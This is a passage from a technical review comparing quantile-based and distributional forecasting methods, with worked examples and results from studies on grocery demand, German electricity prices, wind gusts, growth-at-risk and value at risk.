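Both the copula and the Schaake shuffle assume that past dependence will continue. Suppose the bakery correctly estimates a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days and stocks up to the 0.95 quantile of the week's demand. If the correlation then rises to 0.7, the bakery will run out in 9% of weeks instead of 5%, even if every daily distribution is still correct. Giving recent data more weight, as Pinson and colleagues did, helps with slow changes but reacts late to sudden ones. PathFM can also be wrong if a new series behaves differently from those it was trained on.

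The forecaster must also assume a shape for the tails beyond the outermost predicted quantiles. If a model outputs only levels 0.1 to 0.9 and the days are independent, 79% of simulated weeks include at least one value from these assumed tails. Choi and colleagues used the same exponential tails for every method, so their experiment could not detect errors in the tails.

In Yao and colleagues' tests, replacing flat tails with exponential ones raised the path score of TimesFM-3 with the copula from 0.534 to 0.545. That increase is about ten times the gap between this model and PathFM. When they treated the periods as independent, the same change lowered the score from 0.492 to 0.475. Forecasters therefore have to test the tails and the dependence between periods together.

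A Gaussian copula also makes extremes unlikely to coincide. With a correlation of 0.5, demand that exceeds its 0.99 quantile one day has a 13% chance of doing so the next, compared with 29% under a Student-t copula with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom. The two copulas would look almost the same on ordinary days. A bakery could ignore the difference, but it would matter to a bank adding up losses across markets that tend to crash together.

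## Tests on past data: retail demand, electricity prices and wind

Researchers can also compare forecasting methods on past data. They fit each method to the earlier part of a record, forecast the later part, and score the forecasts against what happened. Many refit the models as the test moves forward, as a business would. These tests compare complete methods, so they are a better guide to what works in a particular field than the experiments above. But it is harder to tell why one method did better, because the methods usually differ in inputs, tuning and training data as well as in output.

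### Perishable food at an online grocer

In *Distributional regression for demand forecasting in e-grocery* (working paper 2018, journal article 2021), Ulrich, Jahnke and colleagues used data from a German retailer that aims to meet demand 97–99% of the time. They forecast daily demand for tomatoes, carrots, grapes, mushrooms and minced meat at six fulfilment centres. They trained each model on twelve months of data, used it to forecast the next month, and then moved the window forward. The test ran from September 2016 to August 2017 and included about 300 delivery days.

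Online shopping gives unusually good data for forecasting demand because customers put products in their baskets before they learn what is in stock. The records therefore show demand even when the shop has run out. Customers can also order up to two weeks ahead, while the centre needs about three days to restock, so orders already placed were among the twelve inputs. The others included the price and summaries of past demand.

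The food keeps for only one day, so the newsvendor rule applies. The retailer could estimate the cost of a surplus unit but not the long-term cost of disappointing a customer. Ulrich and colleagues therefore derived the cost ratio from a service level of 97%, which implies that a missing unit costs 0.97/0.03 ≈ 32 times as much as a surplus one. The total cost is then a multiple of the pinball loss at level 0.97. Quantile regression trains on that loss, so the scoring should, if anything, favour it.

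Their preferred method was a form of distributional regression called GAMLSS, short for generalised additive models for location, scale and shape. The forecaster chooses a family of distributions and gives each of its parameters a separate regression, which can include smooth curves. In one simple version for grapes, demand is normal with

$$\mu=h_1(x),\qquad \log\sigma=h_2(x),$$

where $x$ is the median demand on the same weekday in the previous month. Maximum likelihood fits the curves $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the logarithm keeps the standard deviation positive. The 0.97 quantile is $\mu+1.88\sigma$.

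Suppose the model forecasts a mean of 200 packs and a standard deviation of 30 for a quiet day, and 300 and 60 for a busy Monday. The quantiles are 256 and 413. Ordinary linear regression assumes the same spread every day, so with a standard deviation of 45 it would give 285 and 385, which is too many on the quiet day and too few on the Monday.

The next table summarises the results.

| Method | How it gets the 0.97 quantile | Result |
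|---|---|---|
| GAMLSS | From a distribution whose parameters depend on the inputs | Lowest cost on all five products, with the best family for each |
| Linear regression | From a normal distribution with constant spread | Up to 25% of its cost avoidable with GAMLSS |
| Quantile regression | Directly | Low cost, but above the best GAMLSS |
| Quantile forest | From past outcomes in similar conditions | Low cost, but above the best GAMLSS |
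| Random forest with an assumed family | From a forecast mean and a constant spread | Much higher cost |

Ulrich and colleagues tried normal, gamma, Poisson and two negative binomial families. No family gave the lowest cost for every product, and the Poisson did badly. It has only one parameter, so a mean of 200 packs implies a standard deviation of 14 and a 0.97 quantile of about 227. If the true standard deviation were 30, stocking 227 packs would meet demand on only 81% of days. On grapes, the Poisson GAMLSS and three of the random forests missed the 97% target by up to 17%. If demand is normally distributed, a service level of 80% instead of 97% doubles the newsvendor cost.

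Quantile regression and the quantile forest came closer to the 97% target on grapes than the parametric models did, and only the quantile forest exceeded it. But both led to higher costs than the best GAMLSS. As with the "climatological" forecaster, a method can reach the right service level over the year and still set the wrong stock on individual days.

Two things weaken the GAMLSS result somewhat. First, Ulrich and colleagues identified the best family for each product from costs in the test period, while a retailer would have to choose beforehand. With five families, one may come first partly by luck. They recommended research on automatic model selection and followed it up in Ulrich, Jahnke and colleagues (2022), *Classification-based model selection in retail demand forecasting*. Second, GAMLSS could fit curves, and demand for grapes rose along a curve as advance orders increased. Quantile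 regression apparently used straight lines, so some of its extra cost may come from the shape of the regression and not from its loss function.

Even so, the result fits the theory about extreme levels. At each centre, demand exceeds the 0.97 quantile on only about nine of the roughly 300 delivery days in a year. With twelve inputs, that is less than one such day per input, and pooling all six centres would raise it only to 4.5. Under the rules of thumb described earlier, the usual confidence intervals are reliable only with at least 15 per input. Ulrich and colleagues warn that quantile regression is occasionally far off at levels such as 0.99, especially because business customers sometimes place very large orders.

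### Electricity prices for the next day

In Germany's day-ahead market, an auction at noon sets a price for each hour of the following day. Prices can be negative when there is a lot of wind and sun, and they can jump when there is little. Their distribution is therefore skewed and has heavy tails.

In *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*, Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022) used prices from 2015 to 2020 and tested their forecasts on the last 554 days. They trained a neural network on the log score to output a distribution for each hour of the day. One version uses the normal distribution and the other uses Johnson's SU, which has four parameters, for location, scale, skewness and tail weight. They retrained the networks every day on the most recent 1,456 days.

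Marcjasz and colleagues compared these networks with quantile regression averaging, a two-stage method common in this field. First, several models each forecast a single price. Then a quantile regression for each percentile uses those forecasts as inputs to estimate how far prices tend to fall above or below them. They applied the method to four linear forecasts and to four neural network forecasts.

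In the next table, the loss is the average pinball loss over 99 percentiles, in euros per megawatt-hour. Electricity researchers often call this average the CRPS, although it is half the CRPS defined earlier. The last two columns count the hours of the day, out of 24, for which a statistical test found no significant error in coverage.

| Method | Loss | 50% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
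| Past price plus past errors | 3.585 | 21 | 23 |
| Linear forecasts, quantile regression averaging | 1.575 | 10 | 8 |
| Neural forecasts, quantile regression averaging | 1.399 | 6 | 10 |
| Distributional network, normal | 1.348 | 13 | 20 |
| Distributional network, Johnson's SU | 1.299 | 14 | 13 |

The Johnson's SU network had a 7% lower loss than the best quantile method. The normal family achieved about half of that gain, and the more flexible Johnson's SU family added the rest. The simple method in the first row had the best coverage but by far the highest loss.

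The distributional networks beat quantile regression averaging with neural forecasts only when their own forecasts were averaged. Four rounds of tuning gave four networks whose losses differed by up to 10%, and each did worse on its own. The figures in the table come from averaging the four networks' quantiles. Averaging their probabilities instead gave almost the same loss for Johnson's SU, 1.304, but coverage was acceptable for only one hour with the 50% interval and four with the 90% interval. The two methods can produce very different distributions. If two networks forecast normal distributions with a standard deviation of €5, one centred on €40 and the other on €60, averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution centred on €50 with the same standard deviation, while averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks and a standard deviation of about €11.

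This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output type either. The quantile regressions used only the latest 182 days, which contain about two prices above the 0.99 quantile for any given hour. The distributional networks learned the spread from 1,456 days, eight times as many. A network trained directly on pinball loss with the same 1,456 days would have been a closer match to the distributional networks, but the study did not include one.

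### The ranking reverses in 2024

Lebedev, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models*, repeated part of this comparison on German prices from December 2023 to November 2024. This time, linear forecasts with quantile regression averaging had a loss of 4.670, and a distributional network with a normal output had a loss of 6.392. The network was also overconfident, since its 98% intervals covered only 91.5% of prices.

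Most of the gap seems to come from the centre of the forecasts. The network's point forecasts had a mean absolute error of €17.2, compared with €12.7 for the linear model. Lebedev and colleagues trained the network on data up to November 2022, which included the extreme prices of the energy crisis, but kept refitting the linear model on recent data. They did not test Johnson's SU distribution.

Their results for the linear model allow a fairer comparison, because they turned the same point forecasts into distributions in three ways. The first was quantile regression averaging. The second was a normal distribution with a GARCH model, in which the variance depends on the size of recent errors. The third was conformal prediction, which sets the width of each interval from past errors at the same hour. The table gives the share of prices inside each interval and, in brackets, the interval's average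 width in euros.

| Method | Loss | 50% interval | 80% interval | 98% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression averaging | 4.670 | 45.1% (17.9) | 77.9% (39.2) | 96.7% (98.7) |
| Normal with GARCH | 4.662 | 55.2% (23.4) | 84.1% (44.5) | 97.6% (80.8) |
| Conformal prediction | 4.666 | 52.3% (20.5) | 82.1% (39.7) | 98.2% (83.6) |

The losses are within 0.2% of each other, so the choice hardly mattered on average, but it did matter in the tails. The 98% intervals from quantile regression averaging were 22% wider than those from the normal distribution, yet they covered slightly fewer prices. These intervals depend on the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles, and the year of forecasts used to fit those quantiles had only three or four prices beyond each one for each hour of the day. In the middle of the distribution, where data were plentiful, quantile regression averaging gave the narrowest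 intervals, although they were somewhat too narrow.

*Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (2023) estimates the distribution of German prices without assuming a family of distributions. Its method did better than quantile regression averaging and the distributional network in some periods but not all.

### Trading profits as a score

A company that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive cares more about profit than pinball loss. The journal version of the Marcjasz study, *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (2023), so added a simulation of trading with a battery. Trading on the distributional network's forecasts made 8% more profit per transaction than trading on the benchmarks' forecasts.

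Marcjasz (2023), in *Deep learning in point, probabilistic and ensemble forecasting of electricity prices*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the article, gives the trading rule:

1. Use the median forecasts to choose a cheap hour for buying and a later, expensive hour for selling.
2. Offer to buy at any price up to an upper quantile for the cheap hour, and to sell at any price down to a lower quantile for the expensive hour.
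3. Place no orders if trading at both limits would lose money, after allowing for the 10% of energy lost in charging and another 10% in discharging.

Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, argue that profits from rules like this are a poor way to rank forecasts. They analysed a simplified version in which the exchange executes either both orders or neither. A forecast with too much spread leads to looser limits, so the trader makes more trades but earns less on each. A forecast with too little spread has the opposite effect.

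For example, suppose prices in the cheap hour and the expensive hour are independent and normally distributed, with means of €30 and €60 and a standard deviation of €10 each. The trader uses the ends of the 50% interval as limits, and the battery loses no energy. The next table shows the average profit per megawatt-hour.

| Forecast standard deviation | Days with a trade | Profit per day | Profit per trade |
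|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 40% | €16.7 | €41.9 |
| €10 (correct) | 56% | €21.6 | €38.5 |
| €20 | 83% | €27.8 | €33.5 |

The correct forecast earns less per day than the one that is too wide and less per trade than the one that is too narrow. The trading rule in the Marcjasz study closes unmatched positions at the market price, so these figures don't apply to it directly. Still, the 8% advantage in profit per transaction in that study is weaker evidence of good forecasts than the 7% advantage in pinball loss.

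The trading rule also ignores the dependence between hours, which affects the risk of a loss. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two prices, the standard deviation of their difference is €6.3, compared with €14.1 if they are independent. *From electricity prices to profits* (2026) forecasts prices for all hours jointly in Germany and Spain and uses these forecasts to predict the battery's profit. It reports higher profits and lower risk compared with benchmarks that included a method based on quantile regression. The methods differed in more than their treatment of dependence, so the joint forecasts may not account for the whole gain.

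Hirsch and Ziel recommend choosing trades by optimising over a joint forecast, but they show that even the resulting profits may not distinguish a good forecast from a worse one, because many different forecasts lead to the same choice of hours and therefore the same profit. In *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, Nitka and Weron (2023) similarly found that, in the German market, weighting several distributions to minimise the CRPS produced significantly more accurate forecasts than a simple average did, but no higher profits.

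Better distributions can still raise profits in other markets. For trading that continues until shortly before delivery, Marcjasz used a Gaussian copula to join the distributional network's forecasts into price paths. This earned about €2,000 more than the next best method. Earlier work on the same problem had found that using the copula instead of building paths from past errors added only about €500. Better forecasts for each period seem to have added more profit here than better modelling of the dependence between periods.

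### Wind gusts

The closest match between the two ways of forecasting comes from weather forecasting. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, corrected forecasts from 20 runs of a German weather model, using observations from 175 stations. They fitted their methods on data from December 2010 to the end of 2015 and tested them on 2016, for every hour up to 21 hours ahead. The uncorrected runs were far too similar to each other, so their range included only 48% of gusts when it should have included about 90.5%.

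Schulz and Lerch built three neural networks with the same basic design and different outputs:

- The parametric network outputs the location and scale of a logistic distribution cut off at zero, because gusts cannot be negative. It trains on the CRPS.
- The quantile network outputs a whole quantile function and trains on pinball loss averaged over 99 levels.
- The histogram network outputs probabilities for 20 bins and trains on the log score.

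The quantile network represents its quantile function with Bernstein polynomials:

$$Q(\tau)=\sum_{l=0}^{12}\alpha_l\binom{12}{l}\tau^l(1-\tau)^{12-l}.$$

The quantile at each level is a weighted average of thirteen coefficients, and the weight moves from the first coefficient to the last as the level rises. Each coefficient is at least as large as the one before it, so the quantiles cannot cross. The last coefficient, $\alpha_{12}$, is the highest gust the forecast can give. It already has 89% of the weight at level 0.99, which leaves little flexibility for the shape of the far tail.

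The table compares the networks with simpler methods. All figures except coverage are in metres per second.

| Method | CRPS | Coverage (target 90.5%) | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected weather model | 1.33 | 47.9% | 2.85 |
| Logistic, gust forecasts only | 0.95 | 92.5% | 5.94 |
| Logistic, many weather inputs | 0.88 | 91.0% | 5.24 |
| Quantile forest | 0.87 | 91.4% | 5.41 |
| Parametric network | 0.84 | 91.5% | 5.05 |
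| Quantile network | 0.84 | 90.4% | 4.94 |
| Histogram network | 0.86 | 90.2% | 5.07 |

The parametric and quantile networks tied on CRPS. The quantile network had slightly narrower intervals and came closer to the target coverage. The parametric network assumed a slightly too heavy lower tail, but this did almost no harm. More inputs improved the logistic method's CRPS by 0.07, while the difference in CRPS between the networks' outputs was at most 0.02.

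The two networks tied only on average. When Schulz and Lerch tested each combination of station and forecast hour separately, the parametric network was significantly better in 47% of cases and the quantile network in 43%. A forecaster responsible for one airport or wind farm might therefore have good reason to prefer one of them.

Training on pinball loss at 99 levels is nearly equivalent to training on the CRPS, so comparing the quantile and parametric networks is a fairly good test of whether assuming a distribution family helps. The one other difference is that the quantile network received all 20 gust forecasts, while the parametric network received only their mean and standard deviation. The histogram network was trained on a different score, so its slightly worse result may not be due to the bins.

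Schulz and Lerch also scored the forecast probability that gusts would exceed various thresholds. For thresholds above 25 m/s, the uncorrected weather model was no better than long-run frequencies. All the corrected forecasts remained better than those frequencies, but they became less accurate above 30 m/s, especially the quantile forest and the logistic method with many inputs. Of these two, only the logistic method assumes a distribution family, so that assumption is unlikely to be the cause. A better explanation is that both methods fitted each station separately, while the networks learned from all 175 stations together and so had data on many more storms.

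### Why the studies disagree

The results correspond fairly well to how much data each study had for estimating its highest quantiles. In the next table, the electricity figures are for a single hour of the day. The last column compares direct or quantile-based methods with distribution forecasts.

| Test | Observations used to fit the quantiles | Highest level | Expected above it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
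| Online grocer | About 300 per centre | 0.97 | 9 | The best distribution cost less |
| Electricity, 2019–2020 | 182 | 0.99 | 2 | The distribution had a 7% lower loss |
| Electricity, 2023–2024, same point forecasts | About 360 | 0.99 | 4 | Equal loss, but the distribution did better in the tails |
| Wind gusts | About 320,000 | 0.99 | 3,200 | Equal CRPS |

The theory predicts this, but four tests are too few to separate the effect of sample size from the other differences between them. A more direct test would be to train the quantile and parametric wind networks on one station, then ten, then all 175, and compare their errors at levels 0.9 and 0.99.

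How well the distribution family suits the data also matters. For wind gusts, Schulz and Lerch tried three families in the simple method and found only small differences. For electricity prices, replacing the normal distribution with Johnson's SU reduced the loss by nearly 4%. For groceries, the Poisson was so unsuitable that quantile regression was a much safer choice. The Poisson's main failing was that it ties the variance to the mean, which a grocer could have spotted by comparing the variance and mean of the training data.

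## Tests on past data: economic growth and financial losses

Macroeconomists often combine the two methods by estimating a few quantiles of future economic growth directly and then fitting a distribution to them. Most of this work concerns growth-at-risk, the economy-wide counterpart of a bank's value at risk. It is usually the 0.05 quantile of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) over the next quarter or year.

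### Fitting a distribution to four quantiles

The standard method comes from Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016), in *Vulnerable Growth*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report that became a journal article in 2019. They used US data from 1973 to 2015 and two inputs, current GDP growth and the National Financial Conditions Index. The index is a weighted average of 105 measures of financial activity, and it is positive when financial conditions are tighter than average. The method has three steps:

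1. Fit a separate linear quantile regression of future growth on the two inputs at each level.
2. For each quarter, compute the forecast quantiles at levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95.
3. Choose the skewed-t distribution whose quantiles at those levels are closest to the forecasts in squared distance.

The density of the skewed-t distribution is

$$f(y)=\frac{2}{\sigma}\,t(z;\nu)\;T\!\left(\alpha z\sqrt{\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z^2}};\,\nu+1\right),\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma},$$

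where $t$ and $T$ are the density and CDF of the Student-t distribution. The parameters $\mu$ and $\sigma$ set the location and scale, $\nu$ sets how heavy the tails are, and $\alpha$ tilts the curve to one side. When $\alpha$ is zero, the curve is an ordinary Student-t. With four parameters and four quantiles, the curve can usually pass through all four points.

Adrian and colleagues wanted a density partly because the regressions give only a rough quantile function, with noise that makes it hard to convert into probabilities. They also wanted measures of risk that depend on more than one quantile. One was the expected shortfall, here the average growth in the worst 5% of outcomes. Another was downside entropy,

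$$\int_{-\infty}^{m}\big(\log \hat f(y)-\log \hat g(y)\big)\,\hat f(y)\,dy,$$

where $\hat f$ is the forecast density, $m$ is its median and $\hat g$ is the long-run density of growth. It is high when the forecast gives much more weight to very bad outcomes than the long-run density does.

When financial conditions tightened, the lower quantiles of growth fell sharply and the upper ones hardly moved. The fitted distributions were skewed to the left in recessions and closer to symmetric in expansions.

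The quantiles can move this way even if the distribution is not skewed. Suppose that in calm times growth is normal with mean 3% and standard deviation 2%, so its 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles are −0.3% and 6.3%. If tighter credit lowers the mean to 1.4% and raises the standard deviation to 3%, the quantiles become −3.5% and 6.3%. The lower quantile has dropped by more than three points while the upper one has stayed the same, although both distributions are symmetric. Adrian and colleagues fitted a normal distribution whose mean and log variance were linear in the inputs, and it reproduced the pattern. In their out-of-sample test, its log scores were slightly worse than those of the quantile method.

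### The same quantiles, with several peaks

Mitchell, Poon and Zhu kept the quantile regressions but replaced the skewed-t distribution in *Constructing Density Forecasts from Quantile Regressions* (2024). They estimated 19 quantiles, at levels 0.05 to 0.95, sorted them where they crossed, and joined them with straight lines. They used normal tails beyond the outermost levels. The resulting density can have any number of peaks, unlike a skewed-t, which has only one.

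The two methods gave nearly the same expected shortfall over time, and both confirmed that downside risk moves with financial conditions. But the interpolated densities often had two or more peaks in recessions, especially during the 2008 financial crisis, when they were also less skewed than the skewed-t densities. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the main feature of the growth distribution is its changing number of peaks, not its asymmetry. The skewed-t densities alone would have led to a different conclusion from the same regressions.

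A single-peaked curve can get the 0.05 quantile nearly right and still misstate which outcomes are most likely. Suppose the economy has an even chance of recession, with growth centred on −2%, or expansion, with growth centred on 2%, and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in either case. The 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95 quantiles of growth are then about −3.3%, −2%, 2% and 3.3%. A normal curve fitted to them by least squares, as a simple stand-in for the skewed-t, has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points and a 0.05 quantile of −3.5%, close to the true value. But the curve peaks at zero growth, where the true density has a trough. It gives a 19% chance of growth between −0.5% and 0.5%, while the true chance is 6%. The error would matter little to a central bank that tracked only the 0.05 quantile, but a bank preparing for the most likely outcomes would plan for growth near zero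 instead of near −2% or 2%.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the second step on simulated data with no inputs. They drew samples from five known distributions and measured the Kullback–Leibler distance, which is how much worse the fitted density's log score is, on average, than the true density's. A distance of zero means the fitted density matches the true one.

| True distribution | Skewed-t, 100 observations | 19 quantiles, 100 observations | Skewed-t, 1,000 observations | 19 quantiles, 1,000 observations |
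|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skewed to the left | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skewed, with heavy tails | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two peaks | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Three peaks | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The methods perform equally well when the distribution has one peak, even though two of the three single-peaked distributions belong to the skewed-t family. When the distribution has more peaks, the skewed-t does much worse, and ten times as much data does not help. Fitting it to more than four quantiles also makes little difference, so its fixed shape causes the problem.

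Mitchell and colleagues also report that interpolating only four quantiles gives a distance of about 0.3 for every distribution, even with 1,000 observations. That is suspiciously high for the normal distribution, because interpolating its exact quantiles at the same four levels, with exact tails, gives a distance of 0.02 and a variance of 1.08 instead of 1. In their simulation, the mean squared error of the variance was about 1. Most of the error must come from something other than interpolation, perhaps the way the program allocated its random draws, so the result is poor evidence against short lists of quantiles.

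### Whether the peaks are real

Interpolation can also create false peaks in the density when neighbouring quantiles are too close together by chance. Mitchell and colleagues checked how often this happens by applying a statistical test for a single peak to their simulated densities. With normal data and 19 quantile levels, the test wrongly found extra peaks in 34% of samples of 25 observations, 12% of samples of 50, and none of the samples of 250. They find this reassuring because the US record has about 170 quarters.

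But those simulations had no inputs, while the growth regressions have three coefficients at each level. By the rough formula given earlier for quantile crossing, the precision of a gap between quantiles depends on the number of observations per coefficient. The US record has about 57 observations per coefficient, which is close to the simulated samples of 50, where false peaks were fairly common. The estimated quantiles were even less certain in quarters such as the end of 2008, when the inputs were far from their usual values. The simulations therefore don't rule out noise as the source of some of the peaks.

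Other evidence supports several peaks in at least some recessions. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone also found several peaks when financial conditions were tight, using a kernel method, which smooths past outcomes without quantile regression. Another study they cite found several peaks in professional forecasters' combined forecasts around turning points such as the Great Recession. But the peaks were less pronounced in the out-of-sample forecasts than in those fitted to the full record. Adding better predictors made the recession densities more symmetric but did not remove the extra peaks.

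Mitchell and colleagues repeated the out-of-sample test for 1993 to 2015, refitting the regressions each quarter on data back to 1973. The CRPS of the interpolated densities was 1% lower than that of the skewed-t, both one quarter and one year ahead. With shrinkage, which pulls uncertain coefficients towards zero, it was 2% lower. None of the differences was statistically significant. Periods when the density has several peaks are rare and short, so even capturing those peaks correctly would barely change an average score.

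At the shorter horizon, the plain interpolated densities had a worse log score than the skewed-t by 0.23 per quarter. That adds up to about 21 over the 92 quarters, and forecast failures during the financial crisis dominated the total. In a normal tail, a single outcome six standard deviations from the centre raises the log score by 18 compared with an outcome at the centre. The result may therefore depend mostly on the tail that Mitchell and colleagues attached beyond the 0.05 quantile.

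A smaller programming choice also affected the estimates. The original code for the skewed-t evaluated the density only for growth between −15% and 10%. When Mitchell and colleagues used the exact formula instead, the estimates of skewness and tail weight became much more extreme. For some parameter values, these quantities do not exist because the tails are too heavy.

### Volatility models as a rival

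A forecaster can skip the quantile regressions and model the mean and variance of growth instead. The GARCH(1,1) model, which banks have long used for financial returns, updates the variance after every outcome:

$$\sigma_t^2=\omega+a\,e_{t-1}^2+b\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 ,$$

where $e_{t-1}$ is the previous forecast error. A large surprise in either direction widens the next forecast, and the effect then fades. Once the forecaster chooses a shape for the errors, the model gives a complete distribution. It needs no financial data, but it reacts only after growth has already surprised it, whereas a financial index might give an earlier warning.

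*Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk* (Brownlees and Souza, 2021) compared standard models such as GARCH(1,1) with quantile regression in 24 OECD countries. The quantile regressions used several proposed measures of downside risk, including national financial conditions. The two approaches performed similarly out of sample, and the standard models were, if anything, more accurate. This is a broader test than the US studies, because a method that worked only for the 2008 crisis in one country would have little advantage across 24 countries.

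Brownlees and Souza's results may still understate what financial conditions can add. *Why is Growth at Risk?* (Bini and Mueck, 2021), a master's thesis that Brownlees supervised, uses 18 of the 24 countries and describes how the data set handled gaps. Ten of the 18 had no financial conditions index, so Brownlees and Souza assigned them a global average. Four more had partly filled series. The index therefore could not provide a quantile regression for Norway or Portugal with news about local credit. Bini and Mueck also added financial variables to a GARCH-type model and found that they helped to predict the 0.05 quantile, especially during severe financial distress. Quantile regression's weakness may therefore lie partly in how it uses the financial data.

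Carriero, Clark and Marcellino reached a related conclusion in *Capturing macroeconomic tail risks* (2020). They used Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast several economic series together from their recent values, and let the size of the shocks change over time. In one version, the volatility that the series share depended on past financial conditions. Each forecast distribution was symmetric, yet downside risk varied more over time than upside risk, as in the calculation with two normal distributions above. The finding that made growth-at-risk popular therefore doesn't imply that forecasts are left-skewed.

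### Improving the quantile forecasts

Researchers who prefer quantile regression have mostly responded by making its estimates less noisy. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Specification Choices in Quantile Regression for Empirical Macroeconomics*, calculate that with forty years of quarterly data and three coefficients, about 2.7 observations per coefficient fall below the 0.05 quantile. The rule of thumb described earlier is to use extreme-value methods when that figure is under 15 to 20. They tried one such method, but its forecasts were very similar to those of ordinary quantile regression.

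Shrinkage helped more. It took several forms, including Bayesian priors, penalties on large coefficients, and averages of regressions that each use one indicator. In tests on US growth, unemployment and inflation, it generally improved the tail forecasts, with larger gains at longer horizons and when the growth model had many inputs. The most consistent method combined the inputs into a single factor chosen to predict the quantile in question, although its tail forecasts could be very volatile at long horizons. Ordinary quantile regression is therefore a weak representative of direct forecasting. If it performs differently from a well-regularised volatility model, the difference may partly reflect the amount of regularisation as well as the type of forecast.

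*Quantile combination* (Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan, 2024), a working paper from Norway's central bank, averages the forecasts of nine quantile regressions, each with a different indicator. The weights differ by quantile level, so an indicator that predicts bad quarters well can count for more in the lower tail than in the middle. On US growth from 1993 to 2019, using the data available at the time of each forecast, the method beat common ways of combining whole densities, especially in the tails. But it uses only levels 0.1 to 0.9, because the quantiles beyond them depend on one or two events. The last step is again to fit a skewed-t distribution, so any 5% growth-at-risk figure comes from the fitted curve rather than a direct estimate.

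Another response is to correct the quantiles after estimating them. *Calibrated quantile prediction for Growth-at-Risk* (2024) reports that ordinary quantile regression and quantile forests can be poorly calibrated in the tails, and that a correction based on conformal prediction improves estimates for US growth.

The skewed-t step is still used. *FARS* (2025) describes software that fits the curve to quantiles at levels 0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99 and reads growth-at-risk at the 0.01 level. One of its examples has 58 periods and five factors. On average, fewer than one of those periods would fall below the true 0.01 quantile, and fewer than one above the true 0.99 quantile, so the data provide almost no information about two of the five quantiles that determine the curve.

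In *Mixing it up*, a paper on US inflation, European Central Bank economist Schröder (2025) warns that this step can smooth away real peaks. Schröder uses two alternatives. One interpolates a fine grid of quantiles, as Mitchell and colleagues do. The other estimates the density directly as a mixture of up to five normal distributions, whose means and weights depend on the economic inputs. Schröder then divides each change in the forecast distribution among the inputs that caused it. Both models gave a consistent account of inflation risk after the pandemic. Demand recovered first, and then commodity prices and loose policy pushed risks up. Tighter policy later began to pull them down while inflation persisted, and finally high inflation expectations kept up the pressure. The choice between quantiles and a density apparently mattered little for this purpose, given enough flexibility in the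 distribution and shrinkage in both models.

### Too few bad quarters

Any ranking of these methods in the lower tail rests on very few observations. The test period from 1993 to 2015 has 92 quarters and two US recessions. If a forecaster's 0.05 quantiles are correct, growth should fall below them in about 4.6 quarters. A test that rejects the forecasts after nine or more such misses would wrongly reject correct forecasts about 4% of the time. If the true miss rate is 10%, twice what it should be, the test would reject the forecasts only 58% of the time.

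This calculation assumes that misses are independent, but they tend to cluster in recessions, which makes the test weaker still. Adding countries helps less than it would if their data were independent, because the 2008 crisis hit most of them at once. GDP revisions add more uncertainty. Aastveit and colleagues note that revisions affect the tails more than the centre, and found that the best single indicator depended on which version of GDP was used as the truth.

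### Daily losses and value at risk

Banks have far more data. Ten years of trading give about 2,500 daily returns, of which 25 should be worse than the 99% value at risk, the 0.99 quantile of losses. The direct method designed for this problem is CAViaR, short for conditional autoregressive value at risk, which Engle and Manganelli introduced in 2004. It models how one quantile changes from day to day and fits the coefficients by minimising the pinball loss. One version is

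$$q_t=\sqrt{\beta_1+\beta_2\,q_{t-1}^2+\beta_3\,r_{t-1}^2},$$

where $q_t$ is the value at risk and $r_{t-1}$ is the previous day's return.

This version is closely related to GARCH. If returns have mean zero and a distribution of constant shape, value at risk is $z\sigma_t$ for some constant $z$. Multiplying the GARCH equation by $z^2$ gives the CAViaR equation, with $\beta_1=z^2\omega$, $\beta_2=b$ and $\beta_3=z^2a$. For example, suppose $\omega$ = 0.02, $a$ = 0.08 and $b$ = 0.90, with returns in per cent and normal errors. If volatility is 1% and the market then falls by 3%, volatility rises to 1.28% and value at risk rises from 2.33% to 2.98%. Both models can produce this forecast, but they differ in the loss function used to estimate the coefficients and in whether the forecaster has to assume a shape to find $z$.

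The assumed shape of the distribution matters because daily returns have heavy tails, and a fitted normal distribution understates the extremes. If volatility is constant at 1% and returns follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the true 99% value at risk is 2.61%. A normal distribution fitted to a large sample gives 2.33%, and losses exceed that on 1.5% of days instead of 1%.

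The direct estimate avoids this bias but needs more data to be accurate. By the large-sample formulas used earlier, its typical error at the 99% level is 0.45 percentage points with 250 days of data, compared with 0.35 for the normal distribution. With 1,000 days, its error falls to 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the normal. The two errors are equal at about 500 days, or two years of trading. A GARCH model with Student-t errors can avoid most of the normal's bias and still use every observation.

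When volatility changes, CAViaR also has to estimate how quickly risk rises and fades. This is difficult because, at the 99% level, the pinball loss it minimizes depends heavily on a few bad days. However, CAViaR allows extreme losses to follow different dynamics from ordinary volatility, whereas GARCH with a fixed error shape makes all quantiles widen and narrow in proportion.

Filtered historical simulation combines parts of both methods. The forecaster fits a GARCH model to all the returns, divides each return by its estimated volatility, and takes the 0.99 quantile of the rescaled losses. Multiplying that quantile by tomorrow's forecast volatility gives the value at risk. The forecaster can thus use every day's return to estimate how volatility changes, and needs the rare large losses only to estimate the shape of the tail.

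## Results of open forecasting competitions

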